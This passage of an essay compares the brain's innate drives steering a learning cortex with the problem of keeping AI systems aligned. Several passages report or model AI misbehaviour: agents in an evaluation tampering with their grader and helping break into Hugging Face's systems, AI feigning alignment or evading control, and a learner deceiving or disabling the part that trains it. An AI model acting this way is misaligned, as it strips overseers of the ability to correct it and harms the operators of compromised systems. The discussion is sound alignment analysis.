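The example shows that trust depends less on the reasoner's average goal than on how far its goal might differ from the delegator's. Nobody had to measure this difference in the brain, because natural selection weeded out the worst reasoners. That limited the bias in the places where our ancestors lived, but did not guarantee the same in modern settings such as supermarkets. Developers' tests of an AI system likewise cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. A system that behaves loyally in every test may have a small bias everywhere, or a small bias in tests and a large one elsewhere.

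Limits also have to hold. The example assumed that the animal couldn't break its cap, and some of the body's limits come close to this. A person can decide to hold their breath, but if they do it for long enough, they faint and start breathing again. Limits on AI are harder to enforce because an AI may understand them as well as the people who set them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an OpenAI evaluation from earlier that year involving roughly 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 helped break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

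The last requirement is feedback that arrives before the damage is permanent. If the animal learned after each trip what the right distance had been, a single day would reveal b exactly. In the example with two possible biases, choosing the limits after that day would reduce the expected loss from 0.10 to about 0.05. This assumes that the reasoner behaves the same way every day, so the feedback would not expose a reasoner that was loyal on the first day to get more freedom later.

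Animals constantly get this kind of feedback, because a bad plan for finding food leaves them hungry within hours. An AI overseer gets plenty of feedback on coding errors and bad advice, but little on what a system would do if it could seize control. The brain may be a less helpful precedent for this requirement than for the other two.

### Shared fate

Lo and Zhao use a model of natural selection to examine whether dependence on people could keep AI systems helpful, even though AI systems and people don't share a body as a cortex and its drives do. They make no assumptions about what AI systems think or want.

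Its basic unit is an "instance", a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a model. Instances with the same inherited policy, such as copies from one model family, form a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, an instance can use a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people, or use all of them to produce more copies. Lo and Zhao call an instance "aligned" if it provides the service and "self-directed" if it doesn't.

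Self-directed instances multiply faster in normal cycles. But with probability p, a shock such as a flaw in shared weights hits every instance in the lineage at once, and people then restore some of them. If people mostly restore the aligned ones, a lineage that helps some of the time grows a little more slowly but survives, while one that never helps may grow quickly for years and then disappear in a single bad cycle.

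Lo and Zhao calculate the share of aligned behaviour that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth. Let s be the accuracy with which people pick out aligned instances, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and let h be the lineage's ability to restore itself as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. If people provide repairs but no regular rewards, the share is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1),

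or zero if this is negative, and never more than one. The opening term is the value of the insurance. Lo and Zhao call the next term "leakage", because it comes from repairs that go to self-directed instances by mistake. They call the last "substitution", because a lineage that can repair itself has less need of human help.

Suppose a shock happens in one cycle out of fifty and helping costs a tenth of an instance's resources. The formula gives these results:

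| Accuracy of human repairs | AI's ability to repair itself, relative to people's | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

Even under ideal conditions, insurance against rare disasters elicits only a little help, while regular rewards are much more effective. If people also reward instances in normal cycles with 95% accuracy, a reward worth about 11% of an instance's normal output is enough to make full alignment the best policy, even for a lineage that can repair itself. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of kinship. Under this rule, an animal will evolve to help a relative if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely they are related, exceeds the cost to the helper.

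General gratitude isn't enough to favour a helpful lineage over its competitors. Suppose one lineage cures a disease, and the people it saves go on to build more data centres. Every lineage can use those data centres, including the ones that contributed nothing, so the helpful lineage has used its own resources to benefit its competitors. The brain never had this problem because a cortex that finds food feeds its own body rather than a neighbour's, so it benefits without anyone having to judge how helpful it has been.

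The brain also never had to deal with a cortex that could live on its own. AI might gain this ability, and Lo and Zhao show that it could then stop helping people suddenly. If a lineage can invest in repairing itself, its best choice depends on whether a unit of resources gives more protection through self-repair or through helping people. In one of their examples, helping is the better investment, and the best aligned share is about 45%, until self-repair becomes nine times as productive per unit spent as human repair capacity. Beyond that point the share drops straight to zero, so people watching how helpful the AI was would see no warning.

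Alignment can also fade without any new technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, each instance gets less of it as the AI population grows, and helping becomes less worthwhile.

Even if selection preserves some alignment, it may preserve less than people need. In one set of simulations, the human population could keep growing in the long run only if at least 32% of AI behaviour was aligned. Two runs with identical settings had opposite outcomes because their random shocks differed. In one, five early shocks held the AI population back, which gave the human population time to grow and people's repairs time to become more valuable. The other had only one early shock, so the AI population grew too quickly and the human population declined towards zero. People came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 random sequences of shocks.

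The results were different in a simulation where AI couldn't repair itself at all. Only 20% of its behaviour was aligned, well below what people needed, but it couldn't wipe them out. As people became scarcer, they repaired the AI less, each shock did more damage to the AI population, and people recovered. A cortex always depends on the rest of the body in this way, which suggests that the brain's good record may be due more to that dependence than to alignment.

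Several of the model's assumptions make its results too optimistic or too pessimistic. Insurance works only if instances in a lineage behave independently, so that some help and others don't. Copies of the same model may well all behave alike. Lo and Zhao note that a mixed policy then loses its advantage, and with the numbers above and 95% accuracy, the best policy is never to help.

The model may be too pessimistic about people. Checking which AI systems deserve support takes effort, and the model treats the willingness to check as an inherited trait. If everyone benefits equally from well-behaved AI, the people who check have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. But a society can pay people to check, as governments do when they fund food inspectors through taxes, and this doesn't depend on an inherited trait.

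Strict control can't easily replace these incentives. Lo and Zhao find that penalties for self-directed AI encourage real compliance only within a certain range. Penalties that are too weak change nothing, while if they are too strong and the evaluation is imperfect, AI lineages do better by appearing aligned or evading control. Any alignment that control does produce gradually disappears after the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it.

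### Overseers who lack the concepts

An overseer can set a cap only if they know what to measure. The animal in the worked example didn't know the right distance, but it understood the scale it was choosing on. Conitzer uses his fable about humans aligned with ants to ask what happens when the overseer has no such scale. He assumes that the ants have succeeded in aligning the humans, who do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. He then considers a series of arrangements, most of which go wrong.

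In one version, the humans can act freely and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. They set up enormous anteater farms, release the animals beside the colonies and spear them, usually before they have eaten many ants. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of an anteater farm and so could not have prohibited one. Tighter limits on the humans prevent the farms but also most of the help. When a fungus attacks the colonies, humans who can only give advice cannot explain infectious disease to the ants. Humans who can take only actions that ants would recognise lead infected ants away from the nest but cannot use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

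The more generous arrangements have stranger results. If the Ant Hill is sacred and everything else is open to change, humans fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to protecting ants. The ants stay on Earth because living in space would mean altering the hill. If humans instead try to work out what ants would want if they understood the world as humans do, they create a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. After some controversy, the council decides to send ants on journeys at nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster.

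The brain seems to have avoided the antifungal problem. The hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and thirst, has no concept of an antibiotic, yet people could invent antibiotics and take them because drives respond mainly to results. A fever goes down or a child stops crying, even if the older parts of the brain could not have understood the method. But judging by results also led to the anteater farms, and the human equivalent is heroin, which produces the feeling of a good result without the result. An overseer who approves only familiar methods would therefore miss advances like antibiotics, but may approve something like heroin if it looks only at results.

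Human overseers, unlike ants or drives, can ask for an explanation. Few patients could have discovered penicillin, but most can understand that it kills germs, and a regulator can check a trial of a drug that they could never have designed. Conitzer suggests that many people working on alignment may implicitly have in mind an AI less far above us than we are above ants. For an AI like that, explanations would often be enough, although they might lead people to give up some of their wishes. He mentions the difficult position an AI would be in if its users cared what happens to ghosts and it realised that ghosts don't exist.

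## Brain anatomy and the account of a learning part steered by innate drives

In popular accounts of the brain, an old animal brain delegates to a new rational one. This picture comes from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, whose "triune brain" of the 1960s and 1970s had three layers that supposedly evolved one after another. The reptilian brain, at the bottom, consisted of the brainstem and the basal ganglia, which help an animal select its actions. The limbic system, supposedly added in early mammals, surrounded it and included the hypothalamus, the hippocampus (important for memory) and the amygdala (important for fear). The neocortex, the six-layered sheet that forms most of the human cortex, lay on top.

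*The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, which rejects MacLean's model, quotes him comparing the brain's layers to "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time. If he had been right, the brain would look like a good precedent for controlling AI, because an older computer would have kept control of a newer, much more intelligent one.

### Why anatomists reject the three layers

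Anatomists can test this history by comparing living animals. The lamprey, a jawless fish, is especially useful because its ancestors split from ours about 520 million years ago. If lampreys and people share a structure, with the same connections and chemistry, it probably existed before the split. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) describes several such structures. Lampreys have a hypothalamus, a tectum (called the superior colliculus in mammals), basal ganglia that match ours in every detail studied so far, and a pallium, the tissue that develops into the cortex in mammals.

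The pallium is the biggest problem for MacLean's layered model of the brain. According to *Five Breakthroughs*, a review of brain evolution, the amygdala, hippocampus and neocortex all evolved from it. MacLean put the amygdala and hippocampus in his second layer and the neocortex in his third, but the pallium already existed in early vertebrates, long before reptiles.

According to *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*, until recently most anatomists traced the neocortex to reptilian ancestors a little over 300 million years ago and thought the pallium of a fish dealt mainly with smell. But part of the lamprey's pallium contains a map of the retina, other parts receive touch signals from the body, and electrical stimulation of a motor area produces a wide range of movements. Cisek allows that lampreys and mammals might have evolved these regions separately,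 though the matching connections and transmitters suggest that both inherited them from a common ancestor.

Embryonic development supports the same conclusion. *Homology of neocortical areas in rats and primates based on cortical type* reports that the pallium has four sectors in fish, amphibians, reptiles and mammals, and most of the neocortex develops from one of them. Mammals therefore enlarged something their ancestors already had. Lizards are also our distant cousins, not our ancestors, and their brains have been evolving for as long as ours.

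Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen criticized the triune model in their 2020 article "Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside". Salon's *No, you don’t have a “lizard brain”* (2020) brought the article to a wider audience. Teachers have been slow to drop the model. According to an article from McGill University, a study of 20 introductory psychology textbooks found that most mentioned brain evolution and almost all of those described it incorrectly.

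The idea of an older and a newer part is still partly true. *Five Breakthroughs* says that brains before the first vertebrates probably had counterparts of the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain but no pallium. Cisek goes further and traces the whole forebrain above the hypothalamus, including the cortex, to a smell-processing region of the early hypothalamus. So the cortex may have begun as an extension of an older controller. But this happened over 500 million years ago in a small swimming animal looking for food, and no part of that animal could have made long-term plans.

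### Which comparisons with AI fall

The LessWrong history, in which the cortex was first a tool, then an oracle and finally a trusted planner, depends on an animal that managed well without a cortex, then gained one and tried it out before relying on it. No vertebrate did this, because every vertebrate has had some form of both the learning part and the part that steers it. Musk's scheme, in which a computer is added to the limbic system and cortex, has a similar problem. If the cortex was never a new layer on a finished brain, the brain is not an example of adding one safely.

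The anatomy is consistent with a defender's claim that the pallium started small, became enormous in some lineages, and went on serving hunger and fear throughout 500 million years. But the older part was changing too. Byrnes stresses that both parts have expanded and become more elaborate in our lineage, whereas people who supervise AI won't get a new set of drives each time a developer releases a larger model.

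Comparing evolution to AI developers doesn't depend on the brain having layers, and neither does comparing drives to a language model's trained dispositions. Comparing drives to a reward signal does require a brain with two parts, but the parts can be equally old.

### What learns and what is innate

Byrnes calls the triune theory rubbish, but his own account, last revised in January 2026, still divides the brain into two parts, based on what is learned and what is innate. The *learning subsystem*, more than 90% of the human brain by volume, learns from scratch within a lifetime. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome largely specifies.

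| Region | MacLean's layer | Byrnes's subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | Reptilian | Steering |
| Basal ganglia | Reptilian | Mostly learning |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic | Steering |
| Amygdala and hippocampus | Limbic | Learning |
| Neocortex | Neocortex | Learning |

Learning from scratch still requires a lot of innate machinery. The genome provides the learning rules, the rough wiring and settings such as how fast connections change, but not the learned content. At first the learning subsystem's output is useless to the animal and may just make it twitch. Experience then improves the output, much as training improves that of an artificial neural network that starts with random connection strengths.

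The steering subsystem is more like tax software, which programmers fill with specific rules for specific situations. Some of its rules act directly on the body. Mice, for example, apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects birds and is directly connected to another that makes them run. This makes sense because a mouse that had to learn about hawks by trial and error might be killed the first time it met one. Other rules train the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn while a person's might reward gaining social status, so similar learning machinery acquires very different skills.

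Each subsystem needs its own way of processing the senses. The learning subsystem processes vision in the visual cortex and the steering subsystem does so in the superior colliculus. Taste and smell have similar double pathways. In *The Accidental Mind*, the neuroscientist David Linden treats this duplication as a sign of evolution's clumsy design, but Byrnes thinks it is unavoidable. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is probably a bird, and the genome needs a detector for it in a known place to connect it to the circuit that makes the mouse run away. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise that shape, but in an unpredictable set of neurons, so the genome can't connect them to the circuit in advance.

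Cisek's survey fits this account well. In rodents, one part of the superior colliculus receives signals from the space above the animal, and stimulating it produces defensive behaviour and escape. Another part receives signals from below and from the whiskers, and stimulating it makes the animal approach. Predators often attack rodents from above, and rodents usually find their food on the ground.

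Reward connects the two subsystems. When a small boy eats his first ice cream, innate circuits detect sugar and fat and send a reward, which strengthens whatever the learning subsystem was doing and leads it to predict more of the same. After a few summers he gets excited when he hears the van's chimes, and later he saves his pocket money because he has worked out that coins lead to ice cream. The innate circuits contain no information about vans or coins, so the plan to save money, which Byrnes calls an explicit goal, depends on a learned model of the world as well as an innate drive.

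### How good is the evidence for two subsystems?

Some of the support comes from animals distantly related to humans. In fruit flies, smell signals go both to a learning centre called the mushroom body and to a second region, the lateral horn, which Byrnes takes to be the steering side. He suspects that the mushroom body and our cortex have a common origin. He also mentions a study of a nematode worm with one smell pathway for learning and another for innate responses, though he doesn't know whether the learning pathway learns from scratch.

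The main alternative is that evolution works like the pretraining of an AI model, giving an animal one system that is already competent at birth, which experience then adjusts. Double pathways count against this but don't rule it out for the cortex, which could contain a lot of innate knowledge even if the midbrain receives its own visual input. Cisek's account of the early pallium is compatible with that possibility. He describes a set of regions that performed different actions guided by smell, some for eating nearby food and others for travelling in search of more. That sounds less like a general-purpose learner than Byrnes's theory might suggest. Fossils and living lampreys can show that an ancestor had a pallium, but it is much harder to show that the pallium contained no innate knowledge at birth.

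Byrnes also cites the relative size of the telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the cortex and the striatum (the input region of the basal ganglia). It makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. He concludes that flexible intelligence requires a greatly enlarged learning subsystem.

The pattern is suggestive, especially because parrots come close to chimpanzees despite being only distantly related to them. But the telencephalon isn't the same as the learning subsystem, because it leaves out the cerebellum, which Byrnes also counts as learned. Percentages also don't show absolute growth. A human brain has roughly three times the volume of a chimpanzee's, so these figures imply that our telencephalon is about 3.3 times as large as theirs and the rest of our brain is nearly twice as large.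 A large telencephalon is also compatible with either theory, because it could be full of innate circuits.

Volume is also weak evidence about control. The learning part of the human brain is almost seven times the size of the steering subsystem, but a steering wheel is also much smaller than the car it controls. The ratio doesn't show how well a small, simple part can steer a larger one, or whether it would still work if the learner grew another hundredfold.

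### The evidence from cell types

Counts of neuron types provide a different kind of evidence. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Chen and Macosko (2026) draw on recent atlases of the entire mouse brain. Researchers made these atlases by measuring which genes are active in individual cells and grouping similar cells. They found thousands of groups.

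The atlases show the greatest variety of cell types in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum (the output region of the basal ganglia). Many neuroscientists had expected most of the variety to be in the cortex, and one had estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types. Different areas of the cortex contain largely the same types in slightly different proportions, although one area may handle vision and another movement.

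Chen and Macosko explain this with Byrnes's two subsystems. A general-purpose learner can grow by adding copies of the same components, as developers enlarge an artificial network without rewriting its code, but each innate behaviour needs parts of its own. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit that activates dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinates them with breathing, so that food doesn't end up in the lungs. An animal with hundreds of such behaviours would need very many specialised cells.

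Chen and Macosko express the difference as two power laws, in which the number of cell types grows in proportion to Nᵏ, where N is the number of neurons. They say that k is below one for the learning subsystem and above one for the steering subsystem, but they don't give exact values in their text. For illustration, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many cell types if k were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if k were 1.2.

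This law can't hold indefinitely for the steering subsystem, since there would eventually be more types of neuron than neurons. More importantly, the graph of neuron counts against neuron types compares different regions of a mouse's brain, rather than tracking one region as it expands over evolutionary time. "Scaling" suggests the second kind of comparison, and the argument about human intelligence depends on it.

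The variety could also have other causes. One is the way the brain develops in the embryo. Cisek describes the early brain as a tube that divides into segments along its length and into upper and lower zones, with different genes active in each. Neurons from many small segments might keep different patterns of gene activity even if they did similar jobs. The brainstem might also need many kinds of cell because it deals directly with the heart, lungs, gut, face and throat, whether or not it also trains the cortex. And gene activity may be a poor guide to what a cortical neuron does, because two neurons with the same active genes can have learned very different things.

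The thalamus doesn't fit the scheme neatly either. It is part of one of the regions with the greatest variety, but Chen and Macosko don't list it under either subsystem.

Their data are consistent with Byrnes's account, and it is hard to see why a theory of three stacked layers would have predicted them. But they came up with their explanation after seeing the pattern, and they thank Byrnes for inspiring it and for help with the writing. The evidence would be more convincing if someone used his account to predict how cell types differ between two species with different instincts, and then counted the cell types.

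Experiments that stimulate these regions give more direct evidence about drives. Chen and Macosko cite work in which activating particular cells in rodents produced thirst, itching, nausea or a state like that of social isolation. In human patients, electrodes in the midbrain or hypothalamus have produced despair and shame. Stimulation can spread through connected regions, so these cases don't prove that shame originates where the electrode was. But they make it hard to argue that the deeper parts of the brain handle only crude appetites.

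### Why rewarding human flourishing is harder than rewarding sugar

A reward for sugar is fairly easy to build. Sweetness receptors on the tongue send signals to a predictable place in the brainstem, and the genome can connect that place to a reward circuit before the animal has tasted anything. The low battery that stands in for hunger in LeCun's robot works the same way.

Human flourishing is a learned concept, like debt, popularity and soy sauce, and no receptor detects it. Byrnes holds that innate circuits have no access to such concepts unless we can explain how the information reaches those circuits. The genome can't attach a reward to a person's concept of flourishing, because it can't specify where that concept will be. A programmer who builds a learner from scratch has the same problem. Byrnes lists "do whatever my human supervisor wants" among the drives somebody might give an AI,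 and adds that no one knows how to implement it.

Unlike the genome, a programmer can search the network after it has learned the concept. But if she found the part that represented flourishing and rewarded the AI whenever that part became active, the AI could collect the reward by imagining happy people. To get the AI to make people flourish, she needs a signal that depends on what is happening to them. Smiles and questionnaire answers are such signals, but they are easier to produce than flourishing.

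### Sexual desire as a worked case

Sexual behaviour poses a similar problem. To reproduce, an animal must pursue a suitable member of its own species, and in humans suitability depends on many things that no simple detector could recognise. The innate circuits use much cruder information. They receive touch signals, are sensitive to hormones, and may respond to some smells, movements or body shapes, though it is uncertain which of these cues are innate in people. At puberty, hormones change the hypothalamus, and cues that previously had little effect start to matter.

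The learning subsystem then learns to associate other things with these reactions. A teenager may come to feel a jolt at the sight of a particular girl, then at the sound of her voice, and eventually at her name on his phone. No innate circuit can read a name, so his learning subsystem has most likely come to predict the reaction that her presence produces, and the prediction triggers part of that reaction. Byrnes now thinks that the cortex sends signals that are in effect recommendations for such reactions, which the hypothalamus and brainstem may or may not carry out. If so, very little information passes between them. The innate side receives something like "this is one of those situations", without any information about who the girl is or why she matters.

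Even so, innate drives steer the learning part surprisingly well. Most people end up attracted to other adult humans, which is a fairly specific target, and they use their intelligence to pursue it, for example by learning the guitar or carefully rewording a message. A few crude signals can evidently hold a reasoner's attention for decades, which is probably the most encouraging feature of the anatomy for anyone who hopes to steer an AI.

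But the signals don't determine exactly what the desire attaches to. Some people are aroused by shoes, and many by drawings or by novels, which consist entirely of learned symbols. The innate circuits can't correct this, because a convincing novel and a real person may affect them in much the same way.

A species can survive errors of this kind in some individuals, but if a developer runs millions of copies of one AI model, an error would give all of them the same unexpected attachment. Natural selection also adjusted the cues over a huge number of generations, and nobody yet knows precisely what they are, so developers have no finished design to copy.

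### Would a cortex alone be safe?

Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer turned neuroscientist, divides the brain into two parts much as Byrnes does, but he is far more optimistic about AI. In *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the neocortex learns a model of the world and has no goals of its own, while dangerous motives such as greed and the urge to dominate come from the old brain. He concludes that an AI modelled on the neocortex would be no more likely than a map to turn against us.

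Byrnes agrees that a cortex by itself would be harmless, but nobody plans to build only a cortex. A machine without goals wouldn't look for a better solar cell or do anything else its owners might pay for. Somebody has to add a source of motivation, and whether the complete machine is safe depends on what they add, which Hawkins says little about in his argument.

Byrnes also finds a contradiction in how Hawkins describes people. Hawkins associates the neocortex with motives people are proud of, such as wanting to understand the universe, and the old brain with hunger and lust. He hopes that "we", meaning our neocortical selves, will overcome the old brain. But if the neocortex has no goals, it can't want to overcome the old brain. Byrnes concludes that all motives, including the admirable ones, ultimately come from the steering subsystem. Chen and Macosko likewise treat compassion and curiosity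 as innate drives in the steering subsystem.

If this is right, it supports the LessWrong commenter who traced every motive to the older parts of the brain. But the boundary between those parts and the rest of the brain is blurry. A reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might arise from the way the cortex and its neighbours are organised, with no special circuit in the brainstem. He replied that when a connection runs from one subsystem to the other, assigning it to either one is somewhat arbitrary. He finds it more natural to assign it to the brainstem and hypothalamus, but this is partly a choice of labels, and the claim that there are "no exceptions" is weaker if the labels can be changed.

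### Copying human drives

Someone who accepts that an AI needs drives might suggest giving it human ones, as Hinton does with maternal instinct. Chen and Macosko make a more general case. They say that large language models resemble the learning subsystem, since they improve mainly by getting bigger and training on more data, and that developers add alignment afterwards by training them on human judgements of their answers. Animals have many drives that oppose and check one another, and Chen and Macosko suggest that AI may be hard to align because its objectives are too simple.

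Complexity alone can't keep drives from being exploited. Chen and Macosko themselves describe how sugar, drugs and social media exploit human drives, which are as complex as any we know of. Having several drives may help correct the errors of each, as when shame limits greed, but it also gives a clever learner more to exploit.

Byrnes asks which drives developers would include without being told to. He expects that they will need a few simply to make a brain-like AI work, probably including curiosity. AI researchers struggled for a long time to train programs to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, and succeeded with the help of curiosity-like rewards. An AI might also need an innate tendency to pay attention to people and language, as human babies seem to have, or it might spend its time finding patterns in clouds. Both drives matter mostly in early training. A mature AI that wanted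 a better solar cell would look for new information anyway, because it would have learned that this helps. (Language models have learned a great deal without a built-in curiosity drive, but from text that curious people wrote.)

Byrnes doesn't think social drives such as sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness are on this list. His evidence is the high-functioning sociopaths he has known, who could understand other people, use language and mathematics, and carry out elaborate plans. They could have passed an ethics quiz without being moved by any of it. He also cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which describes attempts to teach psychopaths empathy that only made them better at faking it. These examples show that intelligence can coexist with very weak sympathy, but they don't quite show that it could develop with no social drives at all, because sociopaths have some, as he says,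 and grow up among people who have the rest.

He predicts that developers will add whatever drives seem useful to them, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. That drive would work well until the AI became capable enough to raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking into the bank.

To install sympathy instead, developers would first have to know how the brain produces it. This raises the problem of pointing at learned concepts again, because an innate circuit can't recognise that a friend has lost her job. Byrnes has guessed at a way around this. When we imagine someone else's fear, the cortex may produce a faint version of the signals that accompany our own, and innate circuits could respond to that faintness. Those circuits might then combine reactions, so that one person's fear sets off concern in another.

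The same guess suggests why copying sympathy could go wrong. A faint signal might come from imagining another person's feelings, remembering something or picturing what might have been, and Byrnes suspects that innate circuits can't tell these apart. He imagines a circuit that produces an unpleasant feeling when a strong expectation of a small reward alternates with a faint impression of a larger one. The feeling would be jealousy if the larger reward belongs to a neighbour, loss aversion if it is in the past, and a sense of missing out if it never happened. He isn't very confident in any of this, and he has since revised the mechanism it relies on. But if one crude circuit does produce all three, anyone who copied it for its social benefits would get the other feelings as well.

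Human social drives also vary a lot between people. Byrnes thinks the circuits are probably much the same in everyone but have adjustable strengths, and that some are set so low in certain people that they have almost no effect. A developer who copied the circuits perfectly could still choose the wrong settings and create a sociopathic AI. Even typical human settings would give the AI a desire for status, which few people would want in a superintelligent machine.

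### A learner stronger than its steering

Even if developers solved these problems and gave an AI a good set of drives, a sufficiently clever learning part might still deceive the part that trained it, or switch it off. People have begun to do something similar to their own drives. Semaglutide and related drugs imitate a gut hormone, GLP-1, and Chen and Macosko report that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem have receptors for it. A woman who injects semaglutide to lose weight uses her own or her doctor's knowledge of chemistry to reduce her hunger, and her hypothalamus has no mechanism for detecting the injection as a threat.

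On Byrnes's account, her reasoner is still steered by innate drives, because the wish to be healthy or attractive comes from other drives, which have prevailed by more effective means. This is mildly reassuring about people, who have many drives and would hesitate to suppress them all. An AI whose only drive concerned a bank balance would have no other drive to counter it when it found a way to tamper with the signal.

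Byrnes suggests two remedies for a learner that outgrows its steering part, and he has particular doubts about one of them, a built-in wish not to undermine the supervisor. This remedy relies on a hope common among alignment researchers that the wish only has to be approximately right, because an AI that was roughly willing to accept correction would help people fix its remaining faults.

Byrnes worries that a learner's concepts change as it learns. A girl who wants to do what her parents want may discover at fifteen that they disagree, and that their answers depend on how she asks. She then has to work out what doing what they want means. An AI that came to understand its supervisors far better than they understood themselves would face the same problem on a larger scale, and Byrnes thinks it may be unsolvable. The steering part couldn't settle the question, because it never had a concept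 of a supervisor.

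## Experiments on self-control, brain injury and rationalisation

When the man in bed thinks about the gym, either his reasoner is trying to overrule his drives, or, as Byrnes's account implies, his brain is comparing two plans on a single scale, with all the value coming from his drives. Researchers have studied many small versions of this dilemma in experiments, usually with money or snacks.

### Money now or money later

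Many people would take $10 today over $11 in two weeks, but would rather have $11 in a year and two weeks than $10 in a year, even though the extra dollar takes two more weeks in both cases. One formula for this pattern values a reward of u dollars at u if it comes now and at βδᵗu if it comes after t days. δ is a steady discount for each day of waiting, and β is a one-time discount on anything that isn't immediate. If β is 0.8 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, the $11 in two weeks feels like $8.80, so the person takes the $10. A year ahead, β applies to both rewards, which feel like $8 and $8.80, so the person prefers the $11.

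In 2004, Samuel McClure and three colleagues tested whether β and δ come from separate brain systems. They scanned 14 people while they chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The payments ranged from $5 to $40, with dates from the same day to six weeks away. Each person received one of the payments they had chosen. The scanner measured blood oxygen, a rough guide to how active each brain region is.

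When a choice included money that day, activity rose in several regions closely linked to the midbrain's dopamine system, including the ventral striatum and the medial orbitofrontal cortex. The lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, was active regardless of the delay. The prefrontal and parietal regions were more active than the dopamine-linked regions when people turned down immediate money for a later payment, and about equally active when they took the immediate money.

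*Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the work to thirsty people, who chose between small drinks of juice or water available a few minutes apart. However, *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2013) notes that the link between prefrontal activity and patience in this second experiment was only a statistical trend.

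According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Why Your Mind Has a Mind of Its Own*, Jonathan Cohen, who worked on both experiments, concludes from this kind of research that the mind is a "society of minds" in which older, faster systems often override the prefrontal cortex. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People in many cultures reject offers below about 20%, and Cohen suggests that our ancestors, living in small groups, needed to show that nobody could take advantage of them.

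But a player who accepts a low offer also wants something, such as the lunch the money will buy. The conflict may therefore be between two drives, pride and hunger.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged the two-system theory more directly in 2007. They asked people to choose between a fixed sum now and a second sum that varied in size and delay. Activity in the regions supposedly responsible for impatience tracked how much each person valued the delayed sum. A system that responded only to immediate rewards shouldn't show this pattern. A single value signal could also explain McClure's earlier result, because it would rise when a choice includes money today, which usually makes the choice more attractive overall.

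The change of preference itself doesn't require two systems either, because a single rule can produce it. The review *Neurobiology and clinical features of impulse control failure in Parkinson's disease* gives a simpler formula, in which a reward A after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD), and k measures impatience. If k is 0.01 per day, $11 in two weeks is worth $9.65, which is less than $10 now. If both rewards are a year further away, the $10 is worth about $2.15 and the $11 about $2.30, so the larger reward is preferred.

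Recordings from individual brain cells are also evidence against a simple split between old regions that favour immediate rewards and new ones that favour delayed rewards. *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* (2025) cites studies of other primates that found cells representing the value of delayed rewards in the orbitofrontal cortex, the striatum and the amygdala.

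This doesn't prove that the brain calculates a value for every option. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* points out that earlier studies didn't check whether other models of choice would explain the activity better. Someone might compare the two amounts, then the two dates, without working out what either payment is worth to them.

### Dieters and one value signal

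Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, tested an explanation that combines parts of both theories. They scanned the brains of 37 people who said they were dieting. The dieters rated 50 foods for taste and then for health, and the researchers picked for each dieter a food that person had rated as neutral on both. The dieters then chose between that food and each of the others. The researchers gave each dieter the food they had chosen in one randomly selected trial.

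Nineteen of the dieters rejected most foods they found tasty but unhealthy. The other 18 chose on taste alone. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobe, tracked how much the person wanted each food. But this activity reflected both health and taste in the successful dieters, and only taste in the others.

The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), part of the lateral region in McClure's experiments, was more active when people resisted a tempting food than when they gave in. But its activity didn't follow the health ratings, as it should have if the DLPFC produced a separate value signal favouring healthy food. Hare and colleagues concluded that there is only one value signal, in the vmPFC, and that the DLPFC affects what goes into it. For example, if a cream cake scores +3 for taste and −4 for health, a dieter who counts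 only taste will eat it, while one who counts both will get a total of −1 and decline.

Brain scans can't show that the DLPFC caused the healthier choices. The researchers also found no direct link between the DLPFC and the vmPFC, so they proposed that the influence passes through a third region. Because they sorted the dieters by how they chose, we would expect some difference between the two groups' brains.

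The study's biggest limitation for the comparison with AI is that the vmPFC and the DLPFC are both parts of the cortex. It shows how one part of the cortex might influence another, but provides little evidence about how the cortex interacts with the hypothalamus or brainstem. The researchers speculate that the vmPFC originally predicted short-term value and that humans later gained the ability to add long-term concerns. They don't explain why people care about those concerns. A dieter's DLPFC may help health influence the choice of food, but the dieter may care about health because they fear death or want to look good on the beach.

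### Switching off part of the prefrontal cortex

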